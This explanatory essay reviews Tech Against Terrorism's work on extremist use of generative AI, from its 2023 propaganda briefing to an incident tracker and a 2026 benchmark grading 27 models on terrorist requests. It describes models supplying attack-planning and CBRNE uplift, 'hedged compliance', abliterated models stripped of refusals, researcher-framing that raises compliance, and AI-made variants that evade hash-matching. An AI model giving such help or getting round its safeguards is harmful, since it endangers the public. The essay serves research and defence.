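# Tech Against Terrorism's reports on extremist use of generative AI

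## The organisation and its first report on generative AI

Tech Against Terrorism is a London-based non-profit that looks for terrorist material online and helps technology companies deal with it. Since 2023 it has also reported on how terrorists and violent extremists use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It calls the groups, networks and individuals it monitors, both Islamist and far-right, terrorist and violent extremist (TVE) actors. Its first report on the subject, a November 2023 briefing, was about propaganda, and the organisation turned to attack planning later. The briefing's headline figure was an archive of more than 5,000 AI-generated items. How useful that figure is as evidence depends a good deal on who collected the items and how.

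### From UN project to independent non-profit

The organisation dates itself to 2016, which is fair if one counts from the project it grew out of. In April of that year, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), the staff body that serves the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism committee, started a joint project with the Swiss non-governmental organisation ICT4Peace. The project aimed to learn how companies were responding to terrorists' use of their services and to share good practice (CTED, 2016). It took the name Tech Against Terrorism in its second phase, which the partners launched in Brussels alongside RightsCon, a conference on the internet and human rights, according to CTED's *Launch of "Tech Against Terrorism"*. Hadley, the founder, once gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a starting date of April 2017, which fits the second phase better.

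In a 2025 interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Adam Hadley describes coming to this work by accident. He had studied physics, and in 2016 he was a master's student at King's College London, running simple text analysis on an Islamic State magazine. A UN official noticed his dissertation and invited him to join the research project, which was then very small and had Swiss government funding.

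The UN link has loosened since. CTED (2017) still wrote that it led Tech Against Terrorism together with ICT4Peace. Today Tech Against Terrorism describes itself as strictly independent, and a body called the Online Harms Foundation runs it. What remains is recognition and cooperation. CTED (2025) lists four Security Council resolutions that acknowledge the organisation's work, and in June 2025 the two signed a memorandum on working together against terrorist misuse of technology. None of this makes it a UN agency, and its findings on AI are its own. (The organisation's website has the phrase "launched by the United Nations", which is true of the origin and easy to misread as a description of the present.)

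Six governments have paid for Tech Against Terrorism's work: the United Kingdom, Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Korea and Canada. Technology companies also pay, mostly by buying services, as does the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up in 2017. The organisation says it wants equal shares from governments and industry so that neither can pressure it. That seems sensible, though it means some of the companies it criticises are also its customers. Hadley also runs QuantSpark, an AI consultancy, and he told the Combating Terrorism Center that the non-profit would not have lasted this long without nearly free help from QuantSpark's technical specialists. The team has only five to ten people, so its archive will reflect where they happened to look.

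### Alerts and fingerprints

Most of Tech Against Terrorism's work has nothing to do with AI. Its main tool is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, or TCAP, which has run since 2020. According to the organisation's *Transparency Report for Year One of the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP)*, Public Safety Canada, a government department, funded the platform. An analyst finds a piece of propaganda, verifies that it comes from a terrorist group, and submits its web address. The software then emails the company hosting the page, which decides whether to remove it. The software also archives the file and keeps checking whether the page is still up.

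Tech Against Terrorism reports that in the year to November 2022, analysts submitted 18,995 URLs and the platform sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies; 82% of the material flagged in those alerts later went offline. Three years later, the team tested how much it could find in 30 days and reached 10,000 URLs using little more than keyword searches. More than a quarter were still online when it published the result in *Beyond 10,000 URLs*. Ordinary, human-made propaganda was still easy to find in late 2025, and the claims about AI should be read with that in mind.

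The TCAP also defines its target narrowly. Hadley (2023) told the UN committee in October 2023 that the organisation dealt only with official, branded content from groups on terrorist lists, and he accepted that this left a great deal out. By the end of that year, the platform also covered unofficial outlets that support such groups, as well as some instructional material. An image that an anonymous sympathiser makes with an AI app has no group's branding, so the analysts looking for AI-made propaganda were searching partly outside the material their own alert system handled.

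Besides emails, companies use hash-matching, which means computing a digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and comparing it with a shared database of hashes of known material. GIFCT runs such a database for its member companies, which can check uploads against it without exchanging files or user data. In March 2023 it covered roughly 280,000 distinct images and 90,000 distinct videos, according to Thorley's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). Tech Against Terrorism has its own list of 213,512 hashes, according to its *Understanding Hash List Sizes*.

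A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashing, which Thorley calls "locality-sensitive", gives similar pictures similar hashes, so it can still match a picture after slight cropping or compression.

A simplified example shows how even perceptual hashing can miss new versions of known propaganda. A system could divide a propaganda poster into a grid of 16 squares and record 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving a 16-digit fingerprint. It could then declare a match when two fingerprints differ in at most two digits. If somebody saves the poster at lower quality and one digit changes, the system still finds a match. If somebody instead asks an image generator for a new poster with the same slogan but a different figure and setting, seven digits might change. The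 system would then find no match, even though any human viewer would recognise the same propaganda.

If the rule accepted seven differences, it would also match about 40% of unrelated pictures, compared with 0.2% under the stricter rule, assuming their digits are as random as coin tosses. Real systems use longer and much better fingerprints, but they face the same trade-off between missing variants and flagging unrelated pictures.

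Hash-matching has therefore never caught new propaganda on its first appearance, whether a person or a machine made it, because the material isn't in the database yet. Generative AI could change how quickly new variants are made. The people indexing the material can keep up when a variant takes an afternoon to make, since every variant they find becomes an entry that blocks further copies. Perhaps they couldn't if a thousand variants took an afternoon. This was Hadley's worry in November 2023, when The Jerusalem Post, citing an article in *Wired*, quoted him as saying that AI manipulation of imagery at scale "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution" if terrorists started doing it.

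### Guardrails, and who can remove them

Whether they could start depends partly on the AI tools. Developers build guardrails into most of these tools, using training and filters to make the model refuse harmful requests. How well guardrails work depends on who holds the model. People can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and fix a weakness for every user at once. An open-weight model is published as a file that anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter.

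*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that guardrails are much easier to remove from an open-weight model, because the user can retrain it or take out the parts that block harmful use, and that nobody can monitor what happens on a private computer. Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies already on people's machines stay there. It is hard to decide how to treat such models because the same openness lets poorer institutions build on models they could never afford to train and lets outside researchers examine them for flaws.

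Guardrails are also weak against propaganda for a reason unrelated to model openness, because many of the requests useful to propagandists look harmless. For example, someone can generate a picture of a heroic rider at sunset and add a slogan later, or ask for a transcript of a recorded speech, which is a routine office task.

### The cases in the November 2023 briefing

The briefing describes a handful of cases, most of which Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, the accompanying web summary, repeats.

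The largest was a far-right channel on a popular messaging app, with 360 messages, dedicated to racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images. The images allegedly came from a legitimate app on the Google Play Store. If so, an ordinary consumer app produced hateful images in quantity despite any guardrails it had. The case does not show that many people saw the images or that any terrorist organisation was involved. Another case was a far-right guide to "meme war", which encouraged readers to make extremist memes with AI image tools. The guide strongly suggests that its writer wanted others to adopt the technique, but it is only weak evidence that they did.

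The same goes for a guide to using ChatGPT without endangering privacy or security, written by a group that offers technical support to Islamic State sympathisers. The guide suggests that the group expected supporters to use the chatbot and was uneasy about the risks. But the group supported Islamic State rather than being part of it, and the guide does not show what, if anything, its readers used the chatbot for.

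Another Islamic State supporter claimed to have used an open-source AI tool to transcribe and translate a leadership message that the group's official outlets had published. The supporter's word is the only evidence for this. If the claim is true, the tool saved someone the work of transcribing and translating the speech, but did not generate the speech itself. It is also debatable whether transcription counts as generative AI, since the output contains nothing new.

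The remaining cases were posters. A pro-al-Qaeda propaganda outlet based several of them on images that the analysts thought "highly likely" to be AI-generated. This is perhaps the most telling example in the collection, because an outlet that published regularly had made AI part of its routine. However, the AI supplied only the background images, and people made the rest of each poster.

The briefing also covered posters of the al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, whose attack on Israel the month before had led to a large volume of material. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hadley described a sudden surge of AI-generated content around the war. In October, he had told the UN committee that most of the terrorist content from the conflict was graphic and based on images of victims and attacks, and had warned against letting AI draw attention from older methods. Both accounts can be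 true if AI-generated content rose quickly from almost nothing but was still a small part of the total.

Together, the cases support the modest reading in Tech Against Terrorism's web explainer *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* that extremists were mainly using the technology to speed up the production of content that humans were already making.

### Six possible uses

Alongside the cases, the analysts published a taxonomy of six ways in which TVE actors might exploit generative AI. The explainer describes each as something such actors "could" do, so the taxonomy, unlike the cases, lists possibilities rather than findings.

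| Category | What a TVE actor could do | Closest case in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Media spawning | Turn one image or video into thousands of altered variants that escape hash-matching | None |
| Automated multilingual translation | Put published propaganda into many languages, faster than human moderators could follow | The Islamic State speech (one message, by the supporter's own account) |
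| Fully synthetic propaganda | Generate speeches, images or interactive environments from scratch | The far-right image channel; in part, the pro-al-Qaeda and al-Qassam posters |
| Variant recycling | Rework old propaganda into "new" versions that no longer match the original's hash | None |
| Personalised propaganda | Tailor messages and media to recruit particular groups of people | None |
| Subverting moderation | Design variants specifically to get past moderation systems | None |

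Four of the six categories have no example. Three of those four (media spawning, variant recycling and subverting moderation) are the uses that would defeat hash-matching, so Hadley's warning about hash-sharing rested on reasoning about what the technology made possible. The reasoning is decent, but the analysts reported no case of anyone using the technology in these ways. The two guides fit none of the categories because they concern how people learn to use the tools.

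The analysts judged that extremist use of generative AI was experimental and that the risk of wide adoption was low at the time, but they expected the threat to grow.

### What the 5,000 items can and cannot tell

The archive sounds like a measurement, and it would be natural to quote it as one. It isn't, for several reasons.

The organisation compared the 5,000 items with two different totals. In the briefing, they are a small share of all the extremist material its analysts identify each year, which makes AI look marginal. On the website, they are a fraction "of this kind of material available on the internet", which suggests that much more exists outside the archive. Both comparisons may well be correct, but they give readers opposite impressions, and the organisation published neither total.

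The two texts also describe the items differently. The briefing describes them as produced by extremists, whereas the web summary describes them as "shared in" extremist spaces. A hobbyist's AI picture of a crusader that somebody reposts to a neo-Nazi channel would count only under the web summary's wording. The organisation published neither a sampling method nor a breakdown by group or type of content, so outsiders can't tell whether the archive is mostly far-right memes from a few busy channels or content that is more widely spread.

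The analysts judged by eye whether an item was AI-made, and studies differ widely on how well people can do this. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão had 165 people sort portraits into real and artificial. They were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but he had deliberately picked the most convincing fakes, made with a newer image generator than any available in 2023. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) spotted 76% of AI images, and the rate for single images ranged from 32% to 99%, depending largely on how obvious the flaws were. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the human rate was about 85%.

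Most images in any channel are probably not AI-made, so even at those rates, false positives could outnumber correct identifications. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 images out of 1,000 are AI-made. A viewer with the accuracy that *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* found, 76% on AI images and 74% on real photographs, would correctly flag 38 of the 50 but also flag 247 genuine ones. Professional analysts working in 2023 surely did better, because images of that time often had visible flaws and any channel that boasted of using AI made its images easier to identify. Still, the archive has an unknown error rate. Its count could be too high because it includes ordinary digital art, or too low because it misses the most convincing fakes.

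Later evidence supports the cautious half of the verdict better than the alarming half. By 2024 the archive had passed 20,000 items, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, and the organisation now wrote that the threat landscape had changed permanently. The fourfold rise could reflect more propaganda or more collecting, and without a method there is no way to tell which. David Wells (2024), an outside researcher, drew on the briefing in *The Next Paradigm Shattering Threat* and found relatively few signs of terrorist exploitation so far, which he thought unsurprising for such a new technology. Hadley himself told the Combating Terrorism Center in 2025 that "we haven't seen a big shift with AI". He named personalised content as the most worrying trend and put it at 0.01% of activity, presumably meaning "almost none". That September,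 Wells (2025) tried to explain in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* why adoption had been so slow, and described most of it as an improvement on things terrorists already did.

The 2023 briefing is best read as an early account of extremist use of generative AI, and it acknowledges that there was little use to observe. All six categories in its taxonomy concern propaganda and its spread. None covers a person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack, which in hindsight is a large gap.

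## Tracking the move from propaganda to attack planning

After the 2023 briefing, Tech Against Terrorism's analysts kept finding propaganda. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and anti-immigration riots followed. According to CREST, a British centre for security research, the analysts traced a TikTok account that had posted nothing before the attack and then began publishing AI-made protest posters. The posters quickly reached 57,000 views, which the analysts linked to coordinated bot networks.

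The posters are a decent example of AI saving time, since whoever ran the account could make them quickly without a designer. They are weak evidence of influence, because if bots spread them, bots may also account for some of the views, and someone who views a poster may never attend a protest. Other AI images drew far more views. An X account called Europe Invasion posted one within three hours of the murders, and it was viewed about 900,000 times. CREST classes all this as content that spreads distrust and division without directly urging terrorism, so it is at the edge of what a counter-terrorism organisation monitors.

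A year later, in July 2025, Hadley told *The Guardian*, in remarks that ADF Magazine repeated, that terrorists were still using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", and that his organisation had predicted this. But by then police in several countries were investigating people who had asked chatbots for help with violence, and the organisation turned its attention to these cases.

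### What counts as a case

The incident tracker is Tech Against Terrorism's list of publicly known cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant" for terrorism, other violent extremism or "mass violence". In July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the organisation's press release *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). Those seem to be the latest figures. *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, an article on the Czech news site Novinky.cz, repeated them that autumn.

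"Operational" presumably covers cases where somebody used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and excludes the posters and memes in the 2023 archive. The press release doesn't define the term further. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article from the same month, Hadley describes the cases as real plots or attacks, so plots that police foiled count too.

The public cases come from police statements, court papers and news reports. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for justification of an attack. These logs are much better evidence than an analyst's guess about whether a picture is AI-made, because they record what the person asked and what the model answered. Other cases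 rest on a single sentence from the police. When Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged only that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack".

The term "mass violence" covers attackers with no known terrorist motive. Novinky.cz opens its report with the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The tracker probably includes this shooting, which would account for roughly a tenth of the deaths it counts. There is a reasonable argument for counting such cases, because motive often stays unclear for months and a chatbot that helps plan a school shooting has failed in the same way whatever the attacker believes. But including them means the total is not a count of terrorist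 attacks alone.

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The tracker's higher count is compatible with this, since it uses a wider definition and has no stated regional limit. For terrorism in the West, eleven is a better starting point than thirty.

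### Why the totals are hard to read

Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions that cite an AI model "a lagging indicator". They reflect what people did months or years earlier, and they include only conduct that led to a charge. DW adds that security agencies often don't release details of how a suspect used AI. Someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, and an insurgent in a war zone may never be tried. The true number of cases is therefore probably well above 30.

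The count could also rise without terrorists becoming more capable. Wells expected AI to feature in more investigations because so many people, especially young people, now ask chatbots what they used to type into a search engine. In a few years, knowing that a suspect used AI may be about as informative as knowing that they used the internet.

The death total needs even more care. "Linked to" means that people died in an attack in which AI played some part. It doesn't mean that they would have lived if the attacker had had no chatbot. Imagine an attacker who kills ten people after asking a chatbot one question about a venue's layout, and another who gets extensive help with a bomb but whom police arrest the day before. The first adds ten deaths to the total and the second adds none, even though AI did far more for the second. So the total mostly reflects how deadly the attacks were, which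 depends on weapons, targets and luck. (The Czech headline says that more than 70 deaths are "confirmed", which is how a careful phrase turns into a careless one.)

The November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi shows how much a single entry can leave open. In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) says Tech Against Terrorism found that an "Al Qaeda-aligned module", or cell, used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly blast. Tech Against Terrorism presumably took this from Indian investigators or press reports, as it has no access of its own to the suspects' devices.

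The allegation, if true, establishes that members of the cell asked questions, but not that ChatGPT gave them a usable answer, that they followed it when they built the device, or that they couldn't have learned the same thing another way. The last point matters more here than it would for a lone teenager, because a cell with ties to a larger movement may know people who can teach it. A photo caption on the same article uses the words "found to have received AI assistance", which goes further than the evidence described. To show that AI made the attack possible or deadlier, a prosecutor would need the chat logs, forensic evidence that the device matched the advice, and some reason to think the cell would otherwise have failed.

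### The case that little has changed

Wells made the sceptical case in September 2025. He could point to three attacks or attempted attacks with a public AI connection: an explosion in Las Vegas in which the perpetrator died by suicide, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and an incident in New York in which a man allegedly threw a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. He thought it unclear whether at least two of them were terrorism. As far as the public record showed, AI had not provided a capability in any of the three that would have been difficult to get elsewhere.

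He found the same pattern in propaganda. Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the method did not catch on. Only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025 contained AI content.

Wells compared terrorists, who had been slow to adopt AI, with organised criminals, who had quickly adopted it for fraud, fake identity documents and sexual abuse material. Lack of resources is a poor explanation for the terrorists' slowness, because the tools are free and easy to use. An ageing leadership isn't obviously the obstacle either, since long-established criminal hierarchies have managed to adopt AI. Wells suggested that ideology might play a part, and that groups in the regions worst affected by terrorism might find their existing methods good enough.

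In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) reach a similar view from theory. They start from the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. They ask what AI gives a terrorist under the headings of capability, availability and effect.

They largely concede that chatbots are available to extremists, because the tools are cheap, widespread and simple to use. They also see gains in efficiency. A group can research a target faster with a chatbot, but it could already do that research from a laptop, and chatbots still make things up. New attack methods are more speculative, and chemical or biological weapons still demand a great deal of skill. They are even more doubtful about the effect of AI-generated propaganda, because it has to compete for attention with everything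 else that people can now generate, and religious movements risk losing authority if an algorithm writes their material.

Their historical argument seems to me the strongest part, or at least the hardest to dismiss. Terrorists have adopted communication technology early, but for attacks they have preferred whatever is cheap and at hand. They were using knives and vehicles while governments worried about weapons of mass destruction and then about cyberterrorism. Glazzard and his co-authors worry that another round of speculation would take money and attention from more likely threats.

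Hadley replied in *Guardrails Under Test* that he agreed with "nearly all of that reasoning" but drew the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like cheap, simple and adaptable tools, he argued, they should like abliterated models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Users need no account, no company keeps a log, and nobody can withdraw access. He also accepted that organisations adopt AI slowly, and he gave more weight to individuals who radicalise themselves. For them, he argued, the danger comes more from many small pushes over a long conversation, such as correcting a mistake or overcoming a hesitation, than from one decisive secret.

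The reply works well against anyone who expects terrorists to ignore AI. It works less well against the claim that AI won't make them much more dangerous, because a tool can be popular and still add little. It is also in tension with Hadley's admission, in the same article, that the largest open-weight models are too big for an individual to run at home. The models that are cheap and private today are therefore generally not the most capable ones. That could change if small models improve or if somebody hosts a large altered model for others, and Hadley fears the latter.

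Other specialists take a middle position. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that chatbots now give some lone attackers the support that once came from "virtual planners", militants in conflict zones who coached recruits over social media. He expected more attacks to involve AI, but did not expect AI to cause more attacks or make them more successful. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expected AI to lower barriers rather than transform terrorism overnight.

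### The evidence from Boko Haram

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from individual suspects and from what groups publish. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy instead conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both of its main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). She had worked on the movement for almost a decade, which is presumably why the former members agreed to talk to her.

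Her interviewees described AI as a routine part of the war. Both factions had set up specialised AI units and trained people internally. They used mainstream chatbots for help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions, and got around some of the safeguards. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates this use to 2023 and cites a former ISWAP member's claim that the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle.

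This is evidence against the claim of slow adoption. Wells had guessed that groups in the worst-affected regions were content with what they had, but one of the deadliest of them was building a department for AI. It also weakens the point Glazzard and his co-authors make about access, because a group doesn't need every fighter to be online. They cite internet use of only 13% in Chad, one of the countries around Lake Chad where Boko Haram operates. In The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich describes leaders gathering their best people in a room and demonstrating the technology with a projector.

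The claim that AI only makes terrorists more efficient holds up better. Juelich herself writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said that it had considered mass-casualty weapons. Better raids and better-maintained weapons are improvements to an ordinary insurgency. The sceptics are right that AI hasn't changed the nature of terrorism, but greater efficiency alone could still raise the number of victims considerably.

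The advice was not always good. ISWAP reportedly used AI to work out how fighters could copy motorcycle jumps from a film to cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Glazzard and his co-authors call this a "false affordance", where a tool seems to offer something it can't deliver. One former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gave accuracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but ISWAP seems to have used both AI and trial and error for the jumps.

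The study's 27 interviewees had left the movement and agreed to talk, so they are not a random sample of it, and they may misremember, exaggerate or play down what they did. Interviewing most of them more than once (57 interviews in total) helps to catch inconsistencies, but it can't show how often a chatbot's answer worked. Interviews also can't separate the effect of AI from that of experience, captured equipment or new commanders, so a former member who credits AI with better tactics may be wrong about the cause. The study also covers only one movement in one war. It is strong evidence that an armed group adopted AI early and organised itself around it, but it offers very little evidence of how many more people died as a result.

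### How the 2023 forecast held up

Hadley was about half right when he said his organisation had predicted what it was seeing. In its 2023 briefing, Tech Against Terrorism expected use to grow from a low base, and it did. Islamic State supporters translated and repackaged official material with AI, and far-right activists across Europe made large numbers of synthetic images, as the organisation had anticipated in its taxonomy. There is now also some evidence of attempts to get past moderation. CREST describes far-right users who shared ways to make harmful but lawful AI images that platforms wouldn't flag. The more dramatic possibilities are less well supported. In 2025 Wells found little evidence of a surge in terrorist material online or of propaganda that reached new kinds of people more effectively.

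The forecast missed operational use, though there was already a small sign of it. In December 2022, a user on a server run by Islamic State claimed that he had asked ChatGPT how to establish the caliphate and received a list of practical steps. He thought it "smarter than most activists". If Juelich's interviewees remember correctly, Boko Haram was also consulting chatbots by the year of the briefing. Analysts who watch public channels were likely to notice posters first, because people make posters to be seen, while a commander who asks a chatbot about a raid has good reason to keep it secret.

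## The benchmark that tests how AI models answer terrorist requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (CT-AI Benchmark), which puts terrorist requests to many models and grades the answers. This is the simplest way to find out how a particular model would respond, since court files and interviews can only show what people asked in the past. Hadley describes the benchmark as a test of disposition, meaning what a model will do, rather than capability, meaning what it can do. Any model that is good at chemistry will have knowledge of explosives, so he thinks it fairer to hold developers accountable for disposition.

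Tech Against Terrorism calls its benchmark the first test built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. That claim is slightly overstated, because *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes two academic predecessors. A 2024 exercise at West Point, the US military academy, analysed 2,250 requests across five platforms, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard used 3,840 prompts on recruitment, propaganda and attacks. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both. Both were one-off exercises, whereas Tech Against Terrorism plans further rounds.

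Developers also do some testing themselves. According to Heath, who has worked as a tester for OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic used extremism as a test scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He found no similar language in Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the three companies treats terrorism as a separate risk in its framework for severe harms. Outsiders therefore had little basis for comparing different companies' models.

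### How the pilot worked

The analysts first drew up a taxonomy of ways to misuse AI for terrorism. It is far broader than the six propaganda uses in the 2023 briefing, with 151 misuses according to the press release and 152 according to Hadley. The pilot tested only 26 of them.

They then wrote three versions of each request with the same technical content. One stated a wish to cause harm, one gave no particular purpose, and one claimed that the user was a researcher. Each test was a single question and answer in English text. The testers didn't try again after a refusal, build up to a request over a conversation, or use any trick to get around the guardrails.

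The benchmark covered 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were abliterated (modified to remove their refusals), and the testers included them as a worst case.

Finally, the testers graded the answers. "Compliance" here means giving the harmful help requested, not obeying a safety policy. In "hedged compliance", the model opens with a refusal or warning and then supplies the content anyway. The testers also judged uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what a person could gather from ordinary public sources in a comparable time.

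The sources disagree about how many answers there were. DW gives more than 2,300 requests, while the press release has almost 2,500 "prompts", which could suggest that every model faced 2,500 questions. Hadley's wording is clearer: the analysts graded nearly 2,500 responses from all 27 models together, or about 90 per model. (Thirty requests in three versions, put to 27 models, would give 2,430. That fits, but it is only a guess at the design.)

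Hadley directs the benchmark programme and wrote the fullest published account of it. He also runs an AI consultancy, and his non-profit offers to help developers build its taxonomy into their testing, so he has some interest in finding problems. This is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the test, though not a reason to think the figures are wrong. In his account, he doesn't say whether people or another AI model did the grading, or how often two graders agreed. These details matter most for uplift, because grading it takes more judgement than spotting a refusal.

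### What the models answered

About a third of the responses gave usable uplift; DW puts the figure at 32%. Full refusals made up 57% and hedged compliance 15%.

Full refusals made up 57% of responses, leaving 43% that were not. Assuming that no full refusal gave uplift, about three-quarters of that 43% were useful to an attacker, and about 11% of all responses neither fully refused nor helped much. A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, as Tech Against Terrorism warns in its release.

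Hedged compliance is perhaps the most awkward result for developers. In these answers, the model's training had worked well enough for it to detect a dangerous request, but the model still helped. An automatic test that looked only for an apology or warning in the first sentence would count such an answer as safe.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. If these two versions and a third that gave no purpose were equally common, and 32% was the average compliance rate across all three, then models complied with about 37% of the requests that gave no purpose. Most of the 25-point increase would then come from leaving out the harmful purpose, and claiming to be doing research would add only about five points.

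A model can reasonably give some weight to a user's purpose, just as a pharmacist would treat a toxicology student differently from someone who announces a plan to poison a neighbour. But the pharmacist can ask for identification, while the model usually has only the user's word. The case for ignoring the stated purpose is strongest when the content would be dangerous for anyone to have, and weaker when historians, moderators and attackers might all ask the same question.

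Results also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes this to developers building guardrails around the questions they expected. That seems plausible, although some of these subjects are also harder to police. Journalists and dissidents need advice on operational security too, so refusing all such questions would deny help to many people with good reasons to ask.

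The figures for each subject are based on only a few distinct prompts. The 2,500 responses average about 96 for each of the 26 misuses, but these came from 27 models answering the same three or four prompts. One oddly worded prompt could shift the result for a whole subject.

### Which models did best, and how sure the ranking is

Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. MiniMax, from China, was close behind. The two abliterated models ranked lowest, along with two from the French company Mistral. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The good results for Falcon3 and MiniMax support this, but the pilot included only four closed models, so it was a weak test of whether open and closed models differ in general.

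The pilot can separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. If a model would comply with half of all such requests in the long run, a sample of 90 would usually put its score between 40% and 60%, a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. The margin is smaller near the extremes, at about six points for a model that complies with 10% of requests. These figures assume 90 independent questions. If they were really 30 requests in three versions, and a model tended to answer all three alike, the margin for a model that complies with half of requests could approach 18 points.

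A model could rank well in two other ways without being a better product. Every request in the pilot was harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result, even if it were useless to a researcher studying extremism. A weak model may also give little uplift just because it lacks relevant knowledge.

The results are hard to connect to today's leading models. Hadley names model families, including Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Falcon, Mistral and Command R, but not the versions tested. Developers replace their models every few months, so a result for "GPT" soon goes out of date. His list is also incomplete and doesn't mention Gemini or Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office tested both, along with Claude and ChatGPT.

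Results can also vary widely with the test. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in a separate exercise by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%. Yet Meta's Llama 3.1 8B later scored 97 out of 100 for safety on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. The two tests used different products and different questions, so both results may be right, but neither establishes whether Meta's AI as a whole is safe.

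Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound, because real users can persist, rephrase and try tricks. This is surely right for a given model and request, but less clear for the overall average, which depends on the choice of models. If the two abliterated models together complied with about 95% of requests, and the average for all 27 models was 32%, the average for the other 25 was about 27%. A test of single answers also leaves out what a company can do afterwards, such as closing an account or calling the police. These steps offer some protection but are unreliable. OpenAI closed the shooter's account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting but did not call the police.

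Measuring persistence requires a different kind of test. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that simulates whole conversations in which a user may be radicalising, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. This would come closer to testing for the slow encouragement that worries Hadley most.

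### "It was already on the internet"

The most common objection to such warnings is that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, asks whether AI provides anything that a person couldn't obtain otherwise.

Tech Against Terrorism used an uplift test to check whether a model's response gave more help than a web search. For each request, an automated system ran the equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person might find in a comparable time. The graders compared these results with the model's response. If the response added nothing, there was no uplift, however alarming it looked. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) subjects, accuracy also mattered, because a confident but nonsensical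 answer would not help anyone.

By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one CBRNE answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on. These results rule out the simplest form of the objection, that chatbots only repeat the first page of search results.

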